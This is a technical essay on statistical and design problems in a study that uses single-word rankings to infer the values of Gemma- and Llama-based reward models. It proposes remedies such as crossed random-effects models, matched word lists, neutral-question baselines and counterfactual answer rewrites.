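A permutation test measures how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the labels were arbitrary. To test the family difference, a researcher shuffles the labels "Gemma" and "Llama" and recalculates the difference each time. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of arrangements, and that number depends on what the researcher shuffles.

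| What the researcher shuffles | Arrangements | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the ten reward models | 210 | 0.005 |
| The same labels, but only within each developer | 18 | 0.06 |
| Labels of the five base models | 10 | 0.1 |
| Labels of 270 pairs of a model and a prompt | more than 10⁷⁷ | practically 0 |

The study reports permutation tests with p below 0.001 for several moral categories, and sets a threshold of 0.00125 to correct for multiple tests. Shuffling ten models cannot produce a p-value that low, so the tests must have shuffled smaller units, most likely model-prompt pairs. One of the study's figures plots these pairs as separate points with the same significance marks. The public code should show which units the tests used.

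The effect sizes for agency and communion fit this reading. A Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43 between 108 Gemma pairs and 162 Llama pairs gives a t value of 3.2 to 3.5, or p of about 0.001. The same d between four Gemma models and six Llama models gives a t value below 0.7, with p above 0.5. The second t value is somewhat too low, because averaging each model's results over the prompts would remove some of the spread and raise d. But if most of the spread lies between models, d would hardly change, and ten models would be far too few to establish a difference of this size.

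Model-prompt pairs are valid units of analysis for a claim about these ten models, but not for a claim about Llama and Gemma reward models in general, because a new reward model will have its own preferences under all 54 prompts.

The comparison of "Freedom" with "Love" includes more models. Its 21 pairings come from three Gemma and seven Llama models, so here too there are fewer independent observations than pairings: 10 rather than 21.

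### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists ran into this problem with words decades ago. Suppose an experimenter finds that 30 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample from a population but the words as the only nouns and verbs in the language. Herbert H. Clark criticized this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). A "fixed effect" is one whose levels are all in the study. If the words are only a sample, the result might come from a few unusually easy nouns, and testing more people would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the objection back to Coleman in 1964.

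A lexicon probe tests models instead of people. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentile ranks that two models give to five communion nouns.

| Word | Gemma model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| love | 95 | 90 |
| family | 80 | 78 |
| friendship | 70 | 52 |
| support | 40 | 48 |
| neighbors | 30 | 35 |
| **Median** | **70** | **52** |

The Gemma model seems to rank communion 18 points higher by median, but the averages differ by only 2.4. A median resists extreme values but depends on the words near the middle, and here the median is the rank of "friendship". If the list had contained "kinship" instead, with ranks of 45 and 50, those would be the medians and the Llama model would seem more communal. Asking the question in 27 wordings would not reveal the problem, because "friendship" would probably be in the middle each time.

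When a category has dozens of nouns, replacing one moves the median much less than when it has only a few. The choice of nouns still adds uncertainty, but the category medians alone are not enough to estimate it.

Clark's remedy was to run the test twice, once with people as the units (F₁) and once with words (F₂), and combine the results:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

If F₁ is 6 and F₂ is 5, each is significant in a reasonably large study, but min F′ is 2.7, which is not. Many researchers required only that both tests be significant. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) found in simulations that this rule can still produce too many false positives.

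The objection does not always apply. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), carefully matching the words between conditions greatly reduces the bias. The Big Two nouns are not matched, but every model scores the same nouns, so a word that ranks high everywhere cancels out of the comparison between families. Each word's own difference between Gemma and Llama, such as the 18 points for "friendship", remains. One could also argue that the dictionary contains nearly all the relevant words and is not a sample, but this only defends a claim about the dictionary, and the label "communion" suggests a broader one.

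### A model with all three sources of variation

The modern remedy is a mixed model with crossed random effects. "Mixed" means that it combines fixed effects, such as the difference between the families, with random effects, which it treats as draws from a wider population. "Crossed" means that every model scores every word under every prompt. For prompts of one framing, the rank of word w under prompt p in model m is

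$$y_{wpm} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_w + \beta_2 B_m + \beta_3 C_w B_m + (u_w + d_w B_m) + (v_m + c_m C_w) + (q_p + k_p C_w B_m) + \varepsilon_{wpm}$$

$C_w$ is ½ for communion words and −½ for agency words, and $B_m$ is ½ for Gemma models and −½ for Llama models.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | The overall average rank, the average lead of communion words, and the average difference between the families |
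| $\beta_3$ | The Gemma category contrast minus the Llama one, which is the result of interest |
| $u_w$, $d_w$ | The word's general popularity, and its own difference between the families beyond that of its category |
| $v_m$, $c_m$ | The model's general level, and its own leaning towards communion beyond that of its family |
| $q_p$, $k_p$ | The prompt's general effect, and its effect on the gap between the families |
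| $\varepsilon_{wpm}$ | Whatever remains |

The terms $d_w$, $c_m$ and $k_p$ are called random slopes, and they determine how uncertain $\beta_3$ is. With 80 words in each category, four Gemma models, six Llama models and 27 prompts, its squared standard error is approximately

$$SE^2 \approx \sigma_d^2\left(\tfrac{1}{80}+\tfrac{1}{80}\right) + \sigma_c^2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{6}\right) + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{27}$$

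where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding slope. The leftover variation adds very little. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 ranks for words, 5 for models and 2 for prompts.

| Design | Standard error, in ranks |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.0 |
| Ten times as many prompts | 4.0 |
| Twice as many words | 3.7 |
| Twice as many models | 3.3 |
| As above, but ignoring the slopes for words and models | 0.4 |

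A gap of 4 ranks would be one standard error from zero in the full analysis, which could easily arise by chance, but about nine or ten standard errors from zero in the analysis that ignores variation across words and models. The standard deviations are invented, but adding prompts would have little effect whenever prompts vary less than models.

Christian and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixed model to category medians, with fixed effects for the prompts and the data grouped by reward model. The analysis therefore leaves out variation between words. If the grouping allowed only for each reward model's general level ($v_m$), the analysis also left out the reward models' individual leanings ($c_m$), and the reported p-value for the interaction is too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering random slopes whenever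 a condition varies within a group, as word category does within each reward model.

Ten models is a small sample for such an analysis, but not an unusual one. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models perform across languages, fitted crossed random effects to seven models, with a separate slope in each model for how finely its tokenizer splits words. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) included random effects for model family and individual model. A lexicon probe could likewise add terms for developer and base model, though five base models would give only a rough estimate of how much base models vary.

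A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with one model left out at a time. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of how well language models understand implied meaning, did this for an interaction between a model's origin and the test language, and the interaction remained significant every time. For the reward models, leaving out one developer at a time would be better, because dropping one Skywork Gemma model leaves a very similar one in the data. Without Skywork, two Gemma and five Llama models remain, so there are only 21 ways to assign the Gemma and Llama labels.

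None of these analyses can separate the effect of model family from the effect of size among the published models, because there is no large Llama model to compare with the large Gemma ones. Adding reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama would help more than any change to the statistical analysis.

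## Designs that separate values from confounds

A researcher can remove many confounds from a lexicon probe by choosing words more carefully, adjusting for their properties and changing the question. These steps cannot show that what remains is a value, which requires tests with a known answer and comparisons with how reward models score ordinary responses. The table lists the steps in a workable order.

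| Step | What it deals with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Match the words of the two lists | Average differences in valence, frequency, length and word form | Done for adjectives in research on people; a proposal for reward models |
| Fit separate slopes for each model and question | Unequal responses to those properties | Proposal |
| Subtract the result for a neutral question | Bonuses that apply whatever the question | Proposal |
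| Compare with matched random lists | The chance that any two such lists would differ as much | Proposal |
| Leave out words | Dependence on a few words | Similar tests exist for other bias measures |
| Plant a known preference | Whether the probe detects what it should | Done for a language model |
| Change one value in a whole answer | Missing context, frequency and tokenization | Done for sentiment and length, but not for agency and communion |
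| Predict choices and behaviour | Whether the result matters outside the probe | Proposal |

### Matching the words

Matching the communion and agency lists gives them the same average valence, frequency and length. This makes the difference between the lists in the bias formula zero, so it matters little whether Gemma models respond to pleasantness more strongly than Llama models do.

The researcher first discards plurals, nouns for people, words that either vocabulary splits into several tokens, and words with more than one common sense, such as "support". The researcher then pairs each remaining communion noun with the agency noun closest to it in valence and frequency, and drops any noun without a close match. The pairs should be final before anyone looks at a reward score.

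In this example of six pairs, the letter counts are real and the other numbers are invented. Valence runs from 1 to 9, and frequency is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. Each cell gives the communion noun's value first. The last column is the communion-minus-agency difference in percentile rank under "best" questions for a Gemma model, minus the same difference for a Llama model.

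| Communion / agency | Valence | Frequency | Letters | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendship / achievement | 7.6 / 7.5 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 10 / 11 | +8 |
| unity / skill | 6.9 / 6.8 | 4.3 / 4.2 | 5 / 5 | −2 |
| harmony / mastery | 6.9 / 6.8 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 7 / 7 | +5 |
| marriage / victory | 7.0 / 7.1 | 4.6 / 4.7 | 8 / 7 | −4 |
| kindness / courage | 7.4 / 7.5 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 8 / 7 | +3 |
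| loyalty / ambition | 6.7 / 6.8 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 7 / 8 | +2 |

Both lists average 7.08 in valence and 4.15 in frequency, and the average gap is 2 ranks. The six gaps vary so much that this average has a standard error of 1.8. If the gap was 4 ranks for the full lists, matching seems to have halved it, but the result is about equally compatible with no gap and with the original 4 ranks. Lowering the standard error to 0.5 would take about 80 pairs, which would use nearly all of the 162 Big Two nouns, and many of them will have no good partner.

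The main drawback of matching is that it discards words, and, as with any adjustment for valence, the discarded words may be the ones that best represent the value. Matching also can't control for a property that nobody thought to match.

Published word sets show how closely researchers usually match words. *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task* paired English and Spanish words and excluded words with several senses, such as "bank". The two sets had almost identical average log frequencies (1.947 and 1.943), but the Spanish words were 0.7 letters longer. In *Mood modulations of emotional word processing*, the positive, neutral and negative words have average log frequencies of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9. Frequency counts as controlled here, but the positive words are still about 1.6 times as common as the negative ones.

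Balancing a word list on one property does not balance it on the others. *Emotional reactivity and perspective-taking in individuals with and without severe depressive symptoms* used 150 words spread evenly over valence and emotional intensity, but the more pleasant words still tended to be more commonly used, with a correlation of 0.31. A study that matches words should therefore report the remaining difference for every property.

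Many ratings are available to match on. Warriner (2013) collected them for most well-known English words because an older set was too small for large studies. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) covers more than 55,000 words and phrases. AFINN, the sentiment lexicon from the 2025 study of reward models, is too coarse for matching because it uses whole numbers. In RWTH Aachen's copy, "ability" and "accomplish" both score 2 and "acceptance" scores 1.

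Besides valence, these ratings cover dominance, or how much control a word suggests. Matching the lists on dominance would remove much of the difference the probe is supposed to measure. Mohammad points out that research on social judgment also calls this dimension competence, which is close to agency. *Is More Always Better for Verbs?* notes that valence and dominance are strongly related in Warriner's ratings, which can make dominance look like another confound to control.

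Researchers could instead replace the lists with ratings. *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* treats warmth and competence as the core dimensions of social judgment, and they could test how scores change with a word's warmth rating while holding valence constant. This would use many more words and avoid having to classify each one as communal or not.

Another option is to use the adjectives that Abele and colleagues already matched on valence and frequency. Adjectives are awkward answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the prompt could instead ask, "What, in one word, is the best thing a person can be?"

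### Separate slopes for each model and question

Adjustment keeps all the words and subtracts the part of the contrast that a covariate predicts. For model m and question type f, the adjusted contrast is

$$C^{adj}_{m,f} = C_{m,f} - b_{m,f}\,(\bar{x}_{com} - \bar{x}_{ag})$$

where $b_{m,f}$ is the slope for that model and that type of question. In the next example, also invented, the communion words are half a point more pleasant than the agency words.

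| | Measured contrast | Valence slope | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "best" | +7 | 8 | +3 |
| Llama, "best" | +3 | 4 | +1 |
| Gemma, "worst" | −6 | −7 | −2.5 |
| Llama, "worst" | −3 | −5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the models shrinks from 4 ranks to 2 under "best" and from −3 to −2 under "worst". Using a single slope of 6 for both models under "best" would have subtracted 3 ranks from each contrast and left the gap at 4, even though half of that gap comes from valence.

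A slope fitted to the Big Two words can absorb part of a real preference for relationships. Fitting the slope to words outside both lists, such as foods, flowers and furniture, largely avoids this. The public data from the 2025 vocabulary search already include the scores for single-token words, but only for a few questions.

The slopes can go into the crossed random-effects model alongside the terms for words, models and prompts. They should also be allowed to differ between pleasant and unpleasant words, since the relation between sentiment and score is not linear. Noise in the ratings still flattens the slopes, so if 80% of the variation in the ratings is real, the adjustment removes only about 80% of the bias from valence.

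### A neutral question

All 54 questions in the 2026 study by Christian and colleagues ask for the best or the worst of something. A neutral question, such as "Name one thing, in one word", would show how the models rank the same nouns without that request. Subtracting the neutral result from the original results would remove any bonus that a word gets regardless of the question, including steady effects of frequency, spelling and tokenization.

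If the gap between the families were +4 ranks under "best", −1 under "worst" and +1.5 under neutral questions, subtracting the neutral gap would give +2.5 and −2.5. The families would then differ equally under "best" and "worst", and a constant 1.5-rank bonus would have made the two gaps look unequal.

Comparing "best" with "worst" already cancels such a bonus. The neutral question is more useful for the odd result about authority, loyalty and sanctity words, where the gap between the model families goes in the same direction under both framings. If Llama models also rank authority words higher under a neutral question, the cause is probably something like frequency or word form. If the gap appears only under "best" and "worst", Llama models may treat authority as an important topic, whether good or bad. Existing data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

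Using 27 neutral wordings would require 43,740 new scores across the ten models, half as many as in the original study. The subtraction also makes the result noisier, because both measurements contain error.

Subtracting the result for a neutral question does not remove valence, because pleasant words gain under "best" and lose under "worst" relative to that question. If the baseline were a pleasant question instead, such as "Name something pleasant, in one word", any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to pleasantness. But like other adjustments for valence, this baseline might remove some of the value too. There may also be no neutral question, since a reward model may reward cheerful answers to everything. Trying several questions intended to be neutral would give an idea of how much the choice matters.

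### Random lists and missing words

Even after these adjustments, a gap of 2 ranks is hard to interpret without knowing how large a gap two arbitrary lists would show. The researcher can find out by replacing every communion and agency noun with a random noun of similar valence, frequency, length and token status, then measuring the gap again. After K repetitions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random gaps at least as large as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

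When 700 of 9,999 random pairs of lists show a gap at least as large as the real one, p is 0.07. Shuffling the Big Two nouns between the two categories would be a weaker test because it destroys the imbalance in valence and frequency. The random lists reproduce that imbalance, so they show how large a gap it can produce without any contribution from agency or communion.

Comparing a category with random word lists can make an ordinary category look exceptional. Words about relationships appear in similar contexts, so a quirk that raises the score of "friendship" in one model probably raises that of "kinship" too. Random nouns have less in common, so their quirks average out. If the quirks of any two words in an 80-word category have a correlation of only 0.05, the category's average varies more than twice as much as that of 80 unrelated words. It would be fairer to add comparisons between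 categories that have a topic but express no obvious value, such as desserts and flowers, though this would require scoring several thousand more nouns.

The researcher can use the existing scores to recalculate the gap with each word left out in turn, then report the range. In a list of 80 words, dropping a noun that is 40 ranks above the average changes that average by about half a rank, so one word will rarely decide the result. Dropping related words together is more revealing. If the gap vanished without "friends", "neighbors" and "teachers", the probe would mostly have measured a response to nouns for people.

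In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) developed and tested measures of social bias for text and language models. When they cut the word lists for each social group to three or five words, the results still had rank correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 with the original results. This suggests that the measures don't depend heavily on the choice of individual words, but the test would not detect a bias that affects a whole list.

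### Tests with a known answer

Christian and colleagues trained a Gemma model to answer with ten authority words, then used it to choose among eight ways of comparing two language models' probabilities. This is the only test so far in which the researchers knew what they should find. When the chat format was the same as in training, four of the eight methods put all ten words in the top ten. The plain difference in log-probability did not, as one might expect from a measure that gives large values to junk tokens.

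When the chat format did not match, the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR) did best, along with a version that weights the log ratio by the second model's probability alone. The researchers chose MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its sign, whereas swapping them in the other version can rank the words differently.

The experiment validates less than it seems to. These measures all compare language models, and none applies to reward model scores, so the main agency and communion result has not been tested this way. The training and test questions were also rewordings of one another.

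A preference for certain words need not be a value. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, trained 50 copies of a Qwen language model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from short lists. They tracked an internal signal of how strongly the model expects to succeed (the "value" in the title, which is not a moral value). The signal was strongest on the chosen word in 21% of tests before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

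The effect spread beyond the lists to ordinary sentences, where the signal rose about 25 times as much on the trained word as on the other 49 words. When Jiang and colleagues told 20 of the models to use their trained word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. A lexicon probe with "accordion" on its list would probably detect this training, but it would be strange to say that the model values accordions. So an effect that carries over from single words to sentences is not enough to establish a value.

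A better test would deliberately introduce confounds as well as values. Researchers could train four reward models from the same base model, each on comparisons that reward something different.

| What the comparisons reward | Listed words in the answers | What a valid probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Putting relationships before success | None | A shift towards communion |
| Cheerfulness on any topic | None | No shift |
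| Common words over rare ones | None | No shift |
| Mentioning communion words, whether to praise or criticize | Many | No shift |

A probe that passed only the first test would be sensitive but not specific, because it would respond to other things as well as the value. Nobody has published such a test for reward models. It would take several training runs, but models with two or three billion parameters would be large enough, and the 2026 study already trained reward models of those sizes.

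### Changing one value in a whole answer

Full answers allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can change the value an answer expresses and keep nearly everything else the same. For example, a user with one free evening a week might ask whether to spend it training for a marathon or having dinner with old friends. The two answers could be "I'd choose the training, because the dinners can wait" and "I'd choose the dinners, because the training can wait."

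Each question could have two answers that contain the same words, with only one favouring a relationship. Word frequency, tokenization, length and the pleasantness of individual words cannot then explain a difference in score, and a lexicon count would be the same for both answers. The researcher would score both answers to a few hundred such questions and record how often each reward model gives the higher score to the answer favouring the relationship. This share does not depend on how widely a model's scores are spread.

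Minimal pairs remove most word-level confounds, but someone has to write them, and the choice of situations matters as much as the choice of words does in a lexicon. A reward model might also favour the dinner option because it is more sensible advice for most people. That would affect Llama and Gemma models alike, unless they differ in how well they judge advice.

Short artificial answers may still be unlike anything a chatbot would write. Reber and colleagues' RATE method, which has a language model rewrite each answer twice, could extend the test to natural ones. Let $R$ be the reward, $x$ the question, $y$ an answer that puts relationships first, and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of it, where $w$ is 1 for putting relationships first and 0 for putting success first. The effect of the value on this answer is

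$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

An answer that starts out favouring success goes through the same steps in the opposite order, and RATE averages the effects over all the answers.

Without the second rewrite, the rewriter's polishing could reverse the result. Suppose an answer that favours relationships scores 5.0, the version rewritten to favour success scores 5.6, and rewriting that version back to favour relationships gives 6.1. From the first two scores, the reward model appears to favour success by 0.6 points, but comparing the two polished versions shows that it favours relationships by 0.5.

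Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the attribute. They also tested RATE on a classifier that judges only whether a film review is positive, so length should have no effect. They then skewed the sample of 9,374 reviews so that long reviews were more often positive. The simple difference in averages changed sharply, and the estimate from a single rewrite drifted below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

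RATE also changes conclusions about real reward models. Developers designed one model to correct several biases of another, including its preference for long answers. According to RATE, length bias improved less than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

For agency and communion, the first assumption is the weak point. A language model that rewrites an answer to put relationships first will probably also make it warmer and more cheerful. This effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, so the second rewrite does not cancel it, and valence still confounds the comparison. Researchers can instruct the model to keep the same tone and check the result with a sentiment classifier, but Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective. The rewriter should also come from neither the Llama nor the Gemma family,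 in case reward models favour text in the style of their own base model.

Cost is not an obstacle. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Using existing collections of answer pairs would take even less work, but they have their own confounds. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a successor to the leaderboard from which the ten reward models came, for superficial features that reveal which answer counts as better. In the safety questions, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Headings revealed the better answer in the factual questions, and a teacherly opening did so in mathematics. For one subset, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length or formatting rather than words. If the answers that favour relationships in such a collection were also longer, value and length would be confounded, repeating the original problem at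 a larger scale.

*DynaCF* (2026) checks for confounds by neutralizing the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer while keeping its content, then recording how much its lead over the other answer changes and whether it loses. If an answer that favours relationships leads by 0.8 points but trails by 0.3 once its headings are removed, the headings added 1.1 points to its lead and decided the comparison. *RewardExplainer* (2026) accepts an explanation of a reward model's bias only if edits in both directions support it. To show that a reward model values relationships, for example, adding that preference to an answer would have to raise the score and removing it would have to lower the score.

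### Agreement with other measures

Bommasani and Liang took eight criteria from measurement modelling, the social sciences' theory of measuring what nobody can observe directly. The last column applies them to a lexicon probe.

| Criterion | Requirement | Possible test for a lexicon probe |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Passes basic sanity checks | Pleasant words outrank unpleasant ones as the "best thing" |
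| Content validity | Reflects the theory of the concept | The lists differ in agency and communion and little else |
| Convergent validity | Agrees with credible measures of the same concept | Agreement with choices between full answers |
| Predictive validity | Predicts measures of related concepts | Forecasts how a model trained on the reward behaves |
| Hypothesis validity | Helps to answer scientific questions | Traces a planted value from base model to reward model |
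| Consequential validity | Has desirable effects in use | Developers who choose a base model by it get what they wanted |
| Inter-annotator agreement | Does not depend on who annotates | Two teams complete the dictionary's stems alike |
| Sensitivity | Does not depend on arbitrary settings | The result survives other words and wordings |

A measure's failure on one criterion can explain its failure on another. One earlier measure of bias in word embeddings adds a profession's associations with men and women, although bias is the difference between them. Bommasani and Liang compared this measure with a century of American employment statistics for 104 professions. The correlations were −0.65 for gender and −0.90 for race, whereas a valid measure would correlate positively.

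Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to convergent evidence on base models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave language models short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. Each story stated the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars. The model then chose what the expert would say from eight remarks, such as "not amazing".

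A bad cake forces a choice between honesty and kindness. Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people make it, in which the appeal of remark u is a weighted sum:

$$U(u) = \omega_{inf}\,U_{inf}(u) + \omega_{soc}\,U_{soc}(u) + \omega_{pre}\,U_{pre}(u)$$

Murthy and colleagues estimated which weights on three factors best explain a language model's choice of remarks. The factors are how well a remark conveys the truth, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Every remark has to suit a situation, so this method avoids several problems of isolated words.

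They trained eight models, combining two base models (Llama and Qwen), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights these models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of training. The preference data shifted the weights in sensible directions; for example, the dataset that emphasizes harmlessness increased the weight on kindness. But the difference between base models remained, and Qwen models gave more weight to information than Llama models throughout training. Christian and colleagues used a quite different method and found a similar persistence in reward models, so both sets of results indicate that the choice of base model has a lasting effect.

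The two methods give less consistent results about what the mark is. Qwen leaned further towards communion than Llama in the word rankings, but generally put less weight on the listener's feelings in the stories about cakes. This mismatch could arise because being kind about a cake differs from valuing relationships, or because the Qwen models differ in size and purpose. But if both methods measured something close to communion, Qwen would probably score higher than Llama on both.

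The method covers only one kind of situation, and its three goals come from studies of people and may not be the ones that best describe a language model. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, add that simple changes to the prompt can shift the weights drastically.

### Forecasting answers and behaviour

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effects on behaviour, rather than by treating its raw scores as absolute values. The same standard suits probes. If the communion-minus-agency contrast measures a value, it should predict which of two full answers a reward model scores higher.

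Researchers could test this by correlating each reward model's word contrast with the share of minimal pairs in which the model favours the relationship. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation would have to exceed 0.63 with ten models or 0.31 with 40. These thresholds assume that the models are reasonably independent, which checkpoints from one training run are not. There is little reason to assume that the two measures will correlate, since in the study of dialects a model's token scores did not predict its scores on full problems.

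The contrast should predict choices among Llama models alone and among Gemma models alone, because a high correlation across all the models could come entirely from the difference between the two families. It should also predict choices better than each model's valence slope does. If the slope predicts them equally well, the word lists add nothing to a measurement of how much higher the model scores cheerful words.

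Forecasting the behaviour of a trained chatbot is harder because it also keeps leanings from the language model it was trained from. In the standard theory of RLHF, a reward difference of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $\exp(\lambda\,\Delta r)$, where $\lambda$ is again the strength of training. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would side with relationships, assuming $\lambda = 2$ and two reward models on a common scale. The one built on Gemma favours relationships by 0.6 points, and the one built on Llama favours them by 0.2.

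| Chatbot before training | Trained on the Gemma-based reward | Trained on the Llama-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Llama, 30% | 59% | 39% |

Comparing a Gemma chatbot trained on the Gemma-based reward model with a Llama chatbot trained on the Llama-based one would show a difference of 50 percentage points. Swapping only the reward model changes the result by 11 or 20 points, depending on the chatbot. An experiment therefore needs all four combinations of chatbot and reward model to separate their effects.

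Murthy and colleagues have run part of such an experiment. In half of their runs, they trained Llama and Qwen on the scores of ArmoRM, a Llama-based reward model that is also one of the ten in the agency and communion study. Among other quantities, they estimated the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means pure honesty. This balance ended at about 0.7 in all four of these runs. In the other runs, which used the preference data without a reward model, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama ended lower.

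The shared reward model may have caused the two language models to converge. Because the experiment used only one reward model, it can't show whether a Gemma-based one would have led them to a different result. Repeating the runs with a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same comparisons as a Llama-based one would test this. Adding the marathon-and-dinner questions would show whether any difference is related to communion.

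A forecast could also fail because a bias inside a model never reaches its output. Bommasani and Liang found that the internal representations of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, were more gender-biased than its training text, but the text it generated was slightly less biased than the training text.
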